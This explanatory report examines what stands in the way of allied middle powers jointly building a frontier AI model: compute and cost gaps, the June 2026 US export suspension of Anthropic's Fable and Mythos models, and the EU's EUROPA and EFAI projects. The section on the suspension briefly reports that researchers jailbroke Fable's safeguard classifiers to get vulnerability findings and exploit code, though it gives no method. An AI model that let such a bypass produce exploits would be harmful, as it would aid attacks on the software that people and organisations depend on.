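# Obstacles to a joint frontier AI model among allied and middle powers

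## Who the middle powers are and what building a frontier model takes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. As of December 2026, American companies make the strongest ones, Chinese companies are behind them, and no other country has a developer at that level. Since 2025, researchers and politicians have proposed that some of the remaining countries pool money, chips and researchers to train one frontier model and share control of it. Nobody has done this yet, though several partial attempts began in 2026. Older joint projects in aircraft, satellites and submarines give some evidence of what happens when allies try to build something expensive together.

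The political starting point is Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026. Carney argued that great powers had turned economic integration into a weapon, and that middle powers should respond by strengthening themselves and working in "variable geometry", which means different coalitions for different problems. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, the aim on AI was to keep countries from being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies, most of them American, that run the largest cloud data centres.

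Carney's doctrine left open what the coalitions should build, and others soon made proposals. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, urged the EU to start a club of middle powers to pool the costs of frontier development. In September 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to combine computing power and investment, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*.

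### The countries

"Middle power" has no settled definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) applies the term to any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some say over how people use the models, which includes Kenya and Nigeria. A joint model requires a narrower definition, limited to countries that can contribute talent, money, chip-making equipment or energy. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) calls these countries "bridge powers". ECFR's list is the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea.

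Most of the likely partners are allies of the United States, and most belong to at least one of the NATO military alliance, the European Union, and Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Excluding the United States, the three groups overlap as follows.

| Countries | NATO | EU | Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and 16 other EU states | yes | yes | no |
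| Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Malta | no | yes | no |
| Britain, Canada | yes | no | yes |
| Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Türkiye | yes | no | no |
| Australia, New Zealand | no | no | yes |
| Japan, South Korea | no | no | no |

Canada shares intelligence with Australia and has a treaty duty to help defend Poland, but it has no vote on the EU's budget or data law. Japan and South Korea are among the best-equipped candidates, and each has a defence treaty with the United States, but neither belongs to the Five Eyes, NATO or the EU. No existing institution includes all the useful partners, so a joint project must either create a new one or leave some of them out.

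### The inputs

Developers build a frontier model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection as the training process adjusts its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it. In post-training, developers improve the model with expert examples and practice on tasks that a person or program can grade. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model.

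Both stages need chips, whose computing power is usually measured in H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a processor from 2022. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, and Schwab and colleagues use that law to decide which countries host a frontier developer. France and Canada are their borderline cases. Mistral, a French company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, release general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below the threshold.

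An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which is a month for 100,000 H100s and more than nine months for 10,000. Mistral trained its latest large model on 3,800 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell processors, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Even if each of those does the work of two or three H100s, together they match only roughly 10,000 H100s. The leading developers have already exceeded 10^26 operations, which is only California's legal threshold.

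Even with funding, chips take time to obtain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. By May 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) judged that chip production had become a binding constraint on new data centres, because factories take years to build. Middle powers supply much of what the chip industry needs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. But they still buy the processors themselves from Nvidia. Japan's Noetra, a national effort to build models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, all subject to American export law.

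Building a frontier model also takes a lot of electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026, citing Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. Mistral hopes to have 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030. The middle powers differ considerably in their energy supply. Canada has abundant energy while the EU is coping with an energy shock, which is one of the better practical arguments for putting European money into data centres outside Europe.

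The middle powers look strong in AI talent on paper. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left long ago. In Canada, for example, Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal did work that modern AI is built on, but American companies then hired their students and bought the resulting Canadian ventures. A joint laboratory would have to bring such people home, bidding against the richest employers in the industry.

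Data is probably the smallest obstacle. Most training text is public, and partners could share the cost of the expensive part, expert labelling and correction, which companies pay for privately. Careful data selection can also substitute for some scale. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open American model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its data was pruned, deduplicated and curated.

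Cost estimates vary widely because they cover different things. Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading training run to cost several billion dollars by 2028. Keynes, in *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, mentions a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years for the EU to catch up, and compares the idea to an amateur jogger's dream of Olympic sprinting. The lower figure covers one run on chips that somebody already owns, while the higher one is closer to the cost of building an entire industry. For comparison, Brookings puts the expected capital spending of five American companies in 2026 at more than $700 billion. Meta alone has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, while Canada's government has committed C$2 billion to computing capacity.

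The newest input is AI itself, as agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now do much of the work inside a leading laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, in which an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop.

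A joint laboratory could rent AI agents and need fewer scarce engineers. But the best agents belong to the companies it would be trying to catch up with, and access to them can stop, as it did for a time in June 2026 when a US directive led Anthropic to suspend its leading models. The agents are also expensive to run. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per task for the model in the firm's tests.

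### What partners can share and what they cannot

The economic argument for a joint project is based on the fact that developing a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it rises with each user. If development costs F and serving one user for a year costs c, a country with N users pays F + cN in the first year. Six countries that each develop their own model pay 6F in total for development. If they develop one model together, they pay F in total, and each still pays cN to serve its own population. Abecassis and colleagues base their case for pooling on this point, arguing that no single middle power can cover the cost of training alone, but that this cost can be shared.

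The argument is sound but incomplete, because F is a recurring cost. A model that leads in one year is ordinary by the next, so partners would be committing to a continuing programme of experiments and new training runs.

A growing part of a model's ability also comes from what its user spends on running it, because current models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, at 35 on its Intelligence Index at the lowest effort setting and 58 at the highest, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. A member that received the shared weights but had few chips of its own would in practice have a weaker model than its partners, and sharing the cost of training would not change that.

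### Who has the compute

Abecassis and colleagues put AI computing capacity in October 2025 at 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) combined, or about one for every fourteen in the United States. These proportions are more useful than the totals, which are far too low as a count of the world's chips. The totals come from Epoch AI's list of large clusters, and three months later Epoch AI's estimate from chip sales was more than 15 million worldwide, about eleven times the sum of the three figures.

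Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gave a similar estimate in October 2026. Based on customs records and Chinese production, it put the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent. All other countries, including the Gulf states and those of South-East Asia, share the remaining 18 percent or so. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only around 5 percent in 2031.

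Counting compute by location also overstates how much the middle powers control, because a data centre in Europe may well have an American owner. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Stanford HAI estimates that the world total grows 3.3-fold each year, so a coalition that bought a large cluster and then stopped would lose about 70 percent of its share within twelve months.

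A joint project would have to match only one American laboratory, not the United States as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, so the project would need much less than 72 percent of the world's chips. But the amount it needs is growing faster than the world's stock, because Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute more quickly than everyone else.

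### The gap in December 2026

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has the highest score, with 65 points. The best model from a middle power is Mistral Large 4, released on October 6, which Artificial Analysis called the most intelligent model outside the United States and China.

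The firm replaced several of the tests in late October, so scores on the older and new versions can't be compared directly. Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral's new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model* reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on the older version, while Fable 5.2's score of 65 is from the new one. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was tested on both and scored 45 on the older version and 32 on the new one. If Mistral Large 4 still ranked below GLM-5.3, it would score at most 32 on the new version, about half of Fable 5.2's score. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in the new version that sets agents tasks at a computer's command line, allows a direct comparison. Mistral Large 4 scored 27 percent on it, and the leader in October, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 67 percent.

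Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral presents Large 4 as the best open model built in the West and is selling it to businesses that fear losing access to closed models. Artificial Analysis tested a preview before Mistral had finished post-training, so the score may rise. Large 4 also came first on one cybersecurity test, with 82 percent, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0 and 1 percent on that test because they declined tasks. Both beat Large 4 on the two other security tests. At least five Chinese open models were ahead of it on the older index overall.

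South Korea produced eight of the models that Epoch AI classed as notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings. That is a good result for what the country spent, though Brookings does not consider the Korean models equal to the best American or Chinese ones.

### Four kinds of obstacle

Apart from chips and money, the outcomes of the cases depend on four kinds of obstacle. The political obstacle is keeping several governments, each with its own elections, budget and relationship with Washington, committed to a single project for years. The industrial obstacle is competition among national firms and regions for contracts, sites and jobs. On security, partners must decide who may hold the weights and who may see the related secrets and sensitive data. On intellectual property, they must settle who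 owns what each partner brings and what the project creates, and what a member may keep if it leaves.

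## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's leading models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreigners use its two newest models, and within hours the company switched both off for everyone. The ban lasted 18 days. Politicians in several allied countries took it as proof that they could not rely on buying American AI, and the ban is now the most concrete argument for building their own.

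### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, for defensive work. It released Fable to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

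Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. The US government learned of their report, which it and Anthropic interpret differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls after the company refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

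The order reached Anthropic on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

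In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and complained that the government had given no written details of its concern. It later tested other models on the same task. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit. Anthropic is an interested party, but its view has some support within the government. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

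### The return, and OpenAI's staged release

About two weeks of negotiation followed. In a June 26 letter quoted by Reddie (2026), Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough "to permit certain trusted partners", roughly 100 American companies and federal agencies, to use Mythos 5. On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for the rest of its partners, including the foreign ones.

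Anthropic made two kinds of concession. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised US agencies expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help test it, and computing power for the government's own research. It announced no matching commitment to allied governments.

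OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On June 26 it launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI did this at the White House's request, not under an export order. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) quotes a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that this process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". The restriction ended after twelve days, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026).

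### How export control reaches a model on the internet

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American goods, software and technology need a licence before they go to foreigners. It can write new rules for everyone, which takes time, or send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The June letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

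The regulations cover technology that leaves the country and "deemed exports", where someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, which counts as shipping it to that person's home country. Both ideas fit model weights well but fit a chatbot badly, because a user in Toronto who sends a question to Anthropic's servers gets back an answer while the weights stay where they are.

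Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why Commerce would have had trouble in court. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it stated that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it. Commerce could answer that foreigners can "distil" a model by training a copy on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But the rules exempt the version of a program that runs on a computer from deemed exports, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the ban applied equally to Canadians and Germans.

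In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein reads as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

Very few people need to agree to such a letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law required no such review. The request to OpenAI came from the White House instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that even after OpenAI described its plans to senior officials, Lutnick called Altman to warn against going ahead without approval from more agencies. An ally that wanted assurances in June would have struggled to know whom to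 ask.

### How allied governments reacted

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Newsday (2026) reported that Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and asked the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The European Commission was more conciliatory. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that sharing was in both sides' interest. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described Europe as "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

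The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), their joint statement made more modest promises to coordinate more closely and to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

Britain's House of Lords debated the matter on June 16. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, predicting that such restrictions would happen again and proposing that the institute train a British model "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". That budget would pay for a useful model, but one far below the frontier. The minister offered to look into the idea but described a different strategy of making Britain the supplier of technologies "that no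 one else can do without". Of the £1.6 billion the government is putting into sovereign AI, £1.1 billion is for hardware.

So the first responses were largely national. Macron's invitation to other countries to pool computing power came only in September.

Britain had more to lose than most countries because the standing of its AI Security Institute (AISI) depended on testing American models before release. AISI tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June, but did not receive Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on September 1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, though AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

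Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had examined them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official told Politico that the reason was "because they're American companies". On October 12, after lobbying by British ministers, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI would again test models before release. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

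### The argument from unreliable access

Many people cited these events to argue that allies of the United States need a frontier model of their own. They reasoned that access to frontier models matters to a country, and that the United States can withdraw that access and may do so again.

The suspension did little damage. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) points out that Fable had been public for only three days, so few organisations depended on it. Customers could also go back to older models. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, users lost nothing on that task. The premise that access matters is much stronger for Mythos. Christakis argues that European banks, hospitals and cloud providers need a model like it to find and fix holes in their software before attackers find them. A delay of a few weeks could matter a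 lot for that work, but would be an annoyance for most office work.

**The United States can withdraw access**, whatever a court might eventually have decided about the June letter. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening, and OpenAI complied without an order. The R Street Institute argues, however, that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as goods that inspectors can trace by serial number. A closed model has something close to a chokepoint because it runs on servers that its developer controls. That control is missing when a model's weights are already on computers in Paris or Tokyo, whether allies downloaded an open model or trained their own.

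**Washington may restrict access to leading models again.** It already has, in weaker forms, with GPT-5.6 in June and Britain's AISI in September. But these restrictions were short. The Fable ban lasted 18 days, the limits on GPT-5.6 lasted 12, and AISI regained access about three weeks after the September releases. Based on this record, allies should expect to wait while US agencies examine each powerful new model, and to wait longest for models with strong hacking skills. There is no known case of Washington denying one ally a general-purpose model for months to extract something from that ally.

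Motive matters for predicting this, and Christakis makes the best case that the June order was not aimed at allies. The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to pull the model for everybody. When that failed, it used the quickest legal tool it had, export control, which can only distinguish between Americans and foreigners. A government that wanted to keep Fable for Americans would hardly have accepted Americans losing it too. A domestic quarrel may also have been behind the order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

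This account is convincing for June 12 but less so for June 26, when access to Mythos returned along national lines. Lutnick's exemption covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations, so a Canadian working for an approved American company could use the model again while a power company in Canada still had to wait.

Another reply accepts Christakis's account of the motive. If the United States had cut off its allies on purpose, they could at least have asked what it wanted and offered something in return. Instead they lost access as a side effect of a dispute between an American company and its own government, and nobody had to consider what that would mean for a German hospital or a Japanese bank. Christakis, too, criticises the lack of consultation or even notice. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that delegates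 from national AI safety institutes at a meeting in Seoul called for earlier access to relevant US information before any similar action.

The reply is good, but it supports a smaller remedy than a new frontier model. A duty to warn allies, or an exemption for their hospitals and cyber agencies, would address most of the concern. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees have the weakness that Narayan conceded, since they last only as long as the American government wants them to.

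The weakest step in the argument is the claim that allies need their own model. During the 18-day suspension, the sensible fallback for a European company was Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, two American models that were still available. An allied model would have helped only if it had been better than those, or if Washington had withdrawn them too. Its value is therefore mostly as insurance against a wider and longer cut-off than any so far, at a cost of billions of dollars a year.

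Members of a joint model could face the same risk from one another. Christakis notes that European authorities would have come under pressure to act if they had received a credible warning about a dangerous bypass. If France hosted the joint laboratory's servers and French officials received such a warning about the joint model, users in Canada and Japan could lose access overnight, as they did in June, unless each partner had a copy of the weights and the chips to run the model.

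### What it suggests about chips

The Commerce Department did not restrict chip sales to allies in June, so any conclusion about chips is an inference. The inference has some support because the same bureau controls both chips and models. Its legal authority is also clearer for chips, since nobody disputes that sending a processor to Germany is an export.

A chip ban would have a less immediate effect for two reasons. Processors already in an allied data centre would keep working after Washington banned exports, whereas access to Fable ended in an evening. The administration had also been loosening some chip rules. In May 2025 it rescinded a Biden-era regulation that capped chip exports country by country. A former US official quoted by the New York Times called it "absurd" that Washington allowed advanced chips to go to China while stopping Canadians in the United States from using a leading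 model. A joint laboratory would still need new American processors every year or two, and Commerce could refuse each order.

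## Two European public projects: the EUROPA model and the EFAI laboratory

The EU already has a system for buying and sharing supercomputers, and in 2026 it started two joint AI projects that depend on that system. EUROPA, a consortium led by an Italian company, plans to release an open model in 2027. Seven governments announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a planned research laboratory, on December 2. Only EU states have joined so far, but both projects have trouble getting enough publicly owned chips into one place for long enough, and any larger coalition would face the same problem.

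### The Grand Challenge and its winner

On February 13, 2026, the European Commission opened a competition called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. According to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), a single project would win the use of up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. EuroHPC is the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. In return, the winner had to train and publish a model with at least 400 billion parameters (weights). The Commission wanted the model to outperform the best existing systems "on a range of relevant tasks".

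Only companies established in the EU and under EU control could enter the challenge, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. British and Canadian developers were therefore ineligible. Universities could join as partners, but a company had to lead. Applicants had until April 13, two months after the launch (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

On June 19 the Commission named EUROPA the winner. Its leader is Domyn, a Milan company that began in 2016 as iGenius and sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry. Its partner is the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German research organisation. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the model will be open and cover all 24 official EU languages. Domyn had built large models before, and Il Sole 24 Ore lists one with 260 billion parameters among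 the company's products.

The Commission described 400 billion parameters as a scale associated with the world's most advanced systems, but parameter count is a weak test of quality. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters and still scores far below the best American models.

By picking one winner, the Commission avoided an argument over how to divide the work among national firms. The commentator aicentral, in *Sovereign Compute*, objects that the EU now has no fallback if EUROPA fails. This is not a serious worry, because the project leaves at least 97.5 percent of the EU's computing capacity for other users, and a second attempt would require little except time.

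The prize is a share of the existing EuroHPC machines rather than a dedicated cluster, and Domyn (2026) announced the same award as the Commission. Domyn has its own supercomputer, Colosseum, in southern Italy. In August, the company raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90 percent of it borrowed, to expand Colosseum (Stanciuc, 2026). Domyn could use Colosseum to train EUROPA's model, but neither the company nor the Commission promised this in June.

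Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, said on June 25 that the EUROPA model would come out within a year, according to CNA's *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*. Domyn would train it from scratch and publish enough for others to reproduce it. Sharka also expected the first agreements with governments to supply training data within weeks. The model had not appeared by early December 2026, but the promised date was still more than six months away.

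### What EUROPA's allotment could train

EuroHPC's machines contained 30,324 GPUs, the processors that train AI models, when Axner (2026) presented the figures in January. Another 27,104 were due soon. By chip count, 2.5 percent is about 760 GPUs of the existing fleet, or 1,440 of the enlarged one. Running all year, they would supply between 6.6 million and 12.6 million GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour.)

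If each of these GPUs were as fast as an H100 and training ran at 40 percent of that speed, the allotment would provide 1 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^25 operations, a tenth to a fifth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because the existing fleet includes many older, slower chips.

The allotment could still produce a 400-billion-parameter model, thanks to a design the competition rules encouraged. A common rule of thumb is that training takes

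operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens it reads in training. A conventional model uses all its parameters every time, so with 10^25 operations a 400-billion-parameter model could read only about 4 trillion tokens. A "mixture of experts" model consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. If EUROPA's model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, the same budget would cover about 42 trillion tokens. Some of the budget would have to go to experiments, failed runs and post-training, but enough would remain for a competent model.

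EUROPA will probably be a competent model at best. Mistral trained Large 4 on seven to thirteen times as much hardware and is still well behind the frontier. EUROPA also has to cover 24 languages, some of which have little text to train on.

Sharka disagrees that Europe lacks computing power. He told Reuters that EuroHPC is enough because training a frontier model takes far less compute than answering hundreds of millions of chatbot users. His point about users is fair, especially for an open model that governments and companies will run on their own computers, but EUROPA's rivals also spend much more on training alone.

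aicentral makes a bolder claim for the prize, that no private European company has matched 2.5 percent of EuroHPC. The same article reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in February against 13,800 Nvidia GPUs for a data centre near Paris. That one site has about ten times as many GPUs as EUROPA's share of even the enlarged fleet.

### The earlier project, OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM, an earlier European project to build open models for the continent's languages, is a better guide to what EUROPA can do. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced in December 2025 that it had received more than 10 million GPU-hours, about the same as EUROPA's allotment. The hours came from the supercomputers LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. OpenEuroLLM was the first AI project to get what EuroHPC calls strategic access to several of its centres.

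A year later, OpenEuroLLM's website, *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*, presented a 9-billion-parameter model called Prelude, synthetic training data called MultiSynt, and an account of a 32-billion-parameter training run. The project also aims to publish its data, code and evaluation methods, which most companies keep private.

Training EUROPA's planned 400-billion-parameter model may take only slightly more compute than training a conventional 32-billion-parameter model. By the formula above, the conventional model needs nearly as much compute per token as a mixture-of-experts model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time. With roughly OpenEuroLLM's budget, a more efficient design and a company in charge, EUROPA should produce a better model, but not one that competes with those of laboratories that have a hundred times as many chips.

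### EFAI: a laboratory with states as shareholders

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched EFAI at a Paris summit on December 2, 2026, with the European Commission's support. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) called it a historic public-private initiative for sovereign AI research. It appears to be the successor to the Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Frontier AI initiative* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that supported the plan. EFAI launched about nine months after that target, with five more countries and "Future" instead of "Frontier" in its name.

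EFAI will have two legal parts, a consortium and a laboratory. The states are preparing a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form that lets three or more member states own and run digital infrastructure together. The EDIC will collect computing time from its members and from EU programmes, and it will be the shareholder of the laboratory, a non-profit "European company", which is a type of company established under EU law. Libnanews reports that the laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

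The arrangement lets governments control how many hours they contribute, as they like to do, and leaves the laboratory to decide who uses them, since scientists make that decision better. An advisory committee will help pick the laboratory's director, its first research topics and the rules for sharing out public resources. Its members include Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network and Piotr Sankowski of Poland's IDEAS Research Institute. They serve as individuals and don't represent their countries or employers.

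Governments may still interfere with the laboratory. CFG, citing earlier European ventures, warned the planners against running the project by consensus and recommended a board with both technical and political members. With seven shareholder states and others invited, EFAI will need a rule for handling disagreements among them.

Private partners have pledged about €800 million over five years. The founding companies are AMD, an American maker of AI chips, and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. According to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI*, they will contribute computing power and engineering help as well as money. The founders have not published how much each company is giving, or how much of the total is cash. The cash share matters a lot because the laboratory needs money to pay researchers.

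Both companies have other business at stake. AMD is supplying the chips for LUMI-AI, EuroHPC's next large supercomputer in Finland (Lilly 2026, *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*). Schwarz Digits is competing to build one of the EU's planned AI data centres, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*. A laboratory whose researchers learn to use AMD chips or Schwarz servers would be a useful future customer for either company. That doesn't make their pledge a bad deal for Europe, but the laboratory should be free to buy elsewhere. AMD's chips, like Nvidia's, are also subject to American export control.

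The founders put the total at more than €1 billion for the first phase, which seems to include some public computing time. The states are considering a contribution of 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. At an assumed rental price of €2 per hour, those 500 million hours alone would be worth €1 billion. The founders' total therefore either counts the public hours at less than €2 each or excludes most of them, perhaps because no government has committed them yet.

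EFAI has also not settled who will own its results. Its founders want open science, but they also want researchers to start companies when a result has commercial value. Libnanews notes that they have not set licences for the results, models or weights. Suppose a team in Munich trains a model of how objects move, using computing hours from Finland and Poland, and then founds a robotics company. If the weights are open, a Polish competitor can use them immediately, and investors may lose interest in the company. If the company gets exclusive rights, Polish taxpayers have helped pay for a German firm. EFAI plans to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, and ownership would be easier to settle before the laboratory produces anything valuable.

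### What 100 million GPU-hours amounts to

One hundred million GPU-hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. That would be enough for one training run a year at California's threshold, which takes about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s, if EFAI received all the hours, on fast enough chips in one place, and used them for little else.

The Good Lobby describes Stargate Norway, a planned commercial site in Narvik with 100,000 GPUs, almost nine times EFAI's annual average. It is one of the sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme.

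| | GPUs | GPU-hours in a full year |
|---|---|---|
| EUROPA's share of EuroHPC | 760 to 1,440 | 6.6 to 12.6 million |
| EFAI, if the states agree | 11,400 | 100 million |
| Mistral's data centre near Paris | 13,800 | 121 million |
| All of EuroHPC, January 2026 | 30,324 | 266 million |
| Stargate Norway | 100,000 | 876 million |

These counts ignore the large differences between chips. A GPU-hour in 2030 should provide as much computation as several in 2026, so a constant 100 million GPU-hours would provide more computation over time if EFAI got access to new machines.

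The comparison with EuroHPC is perhaps the most worrying for EFAI. EFAI's 100 million GPU hours would have taken up 38 percent of the GPU time on EuroHPC's machines in January 2026, and would still take up a fifth of the enlarged fleet's. Climate scientists, drug researchers and start-ups use those machines now. EFAI's founders have not said which sites would supply the hours or how the seven countries would split them. New supercomputers and purely national machines could provide some of the hours, but a government that promises hours to EFAI will often take them from its own researchers.

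### Why public compute is hard to concentrate

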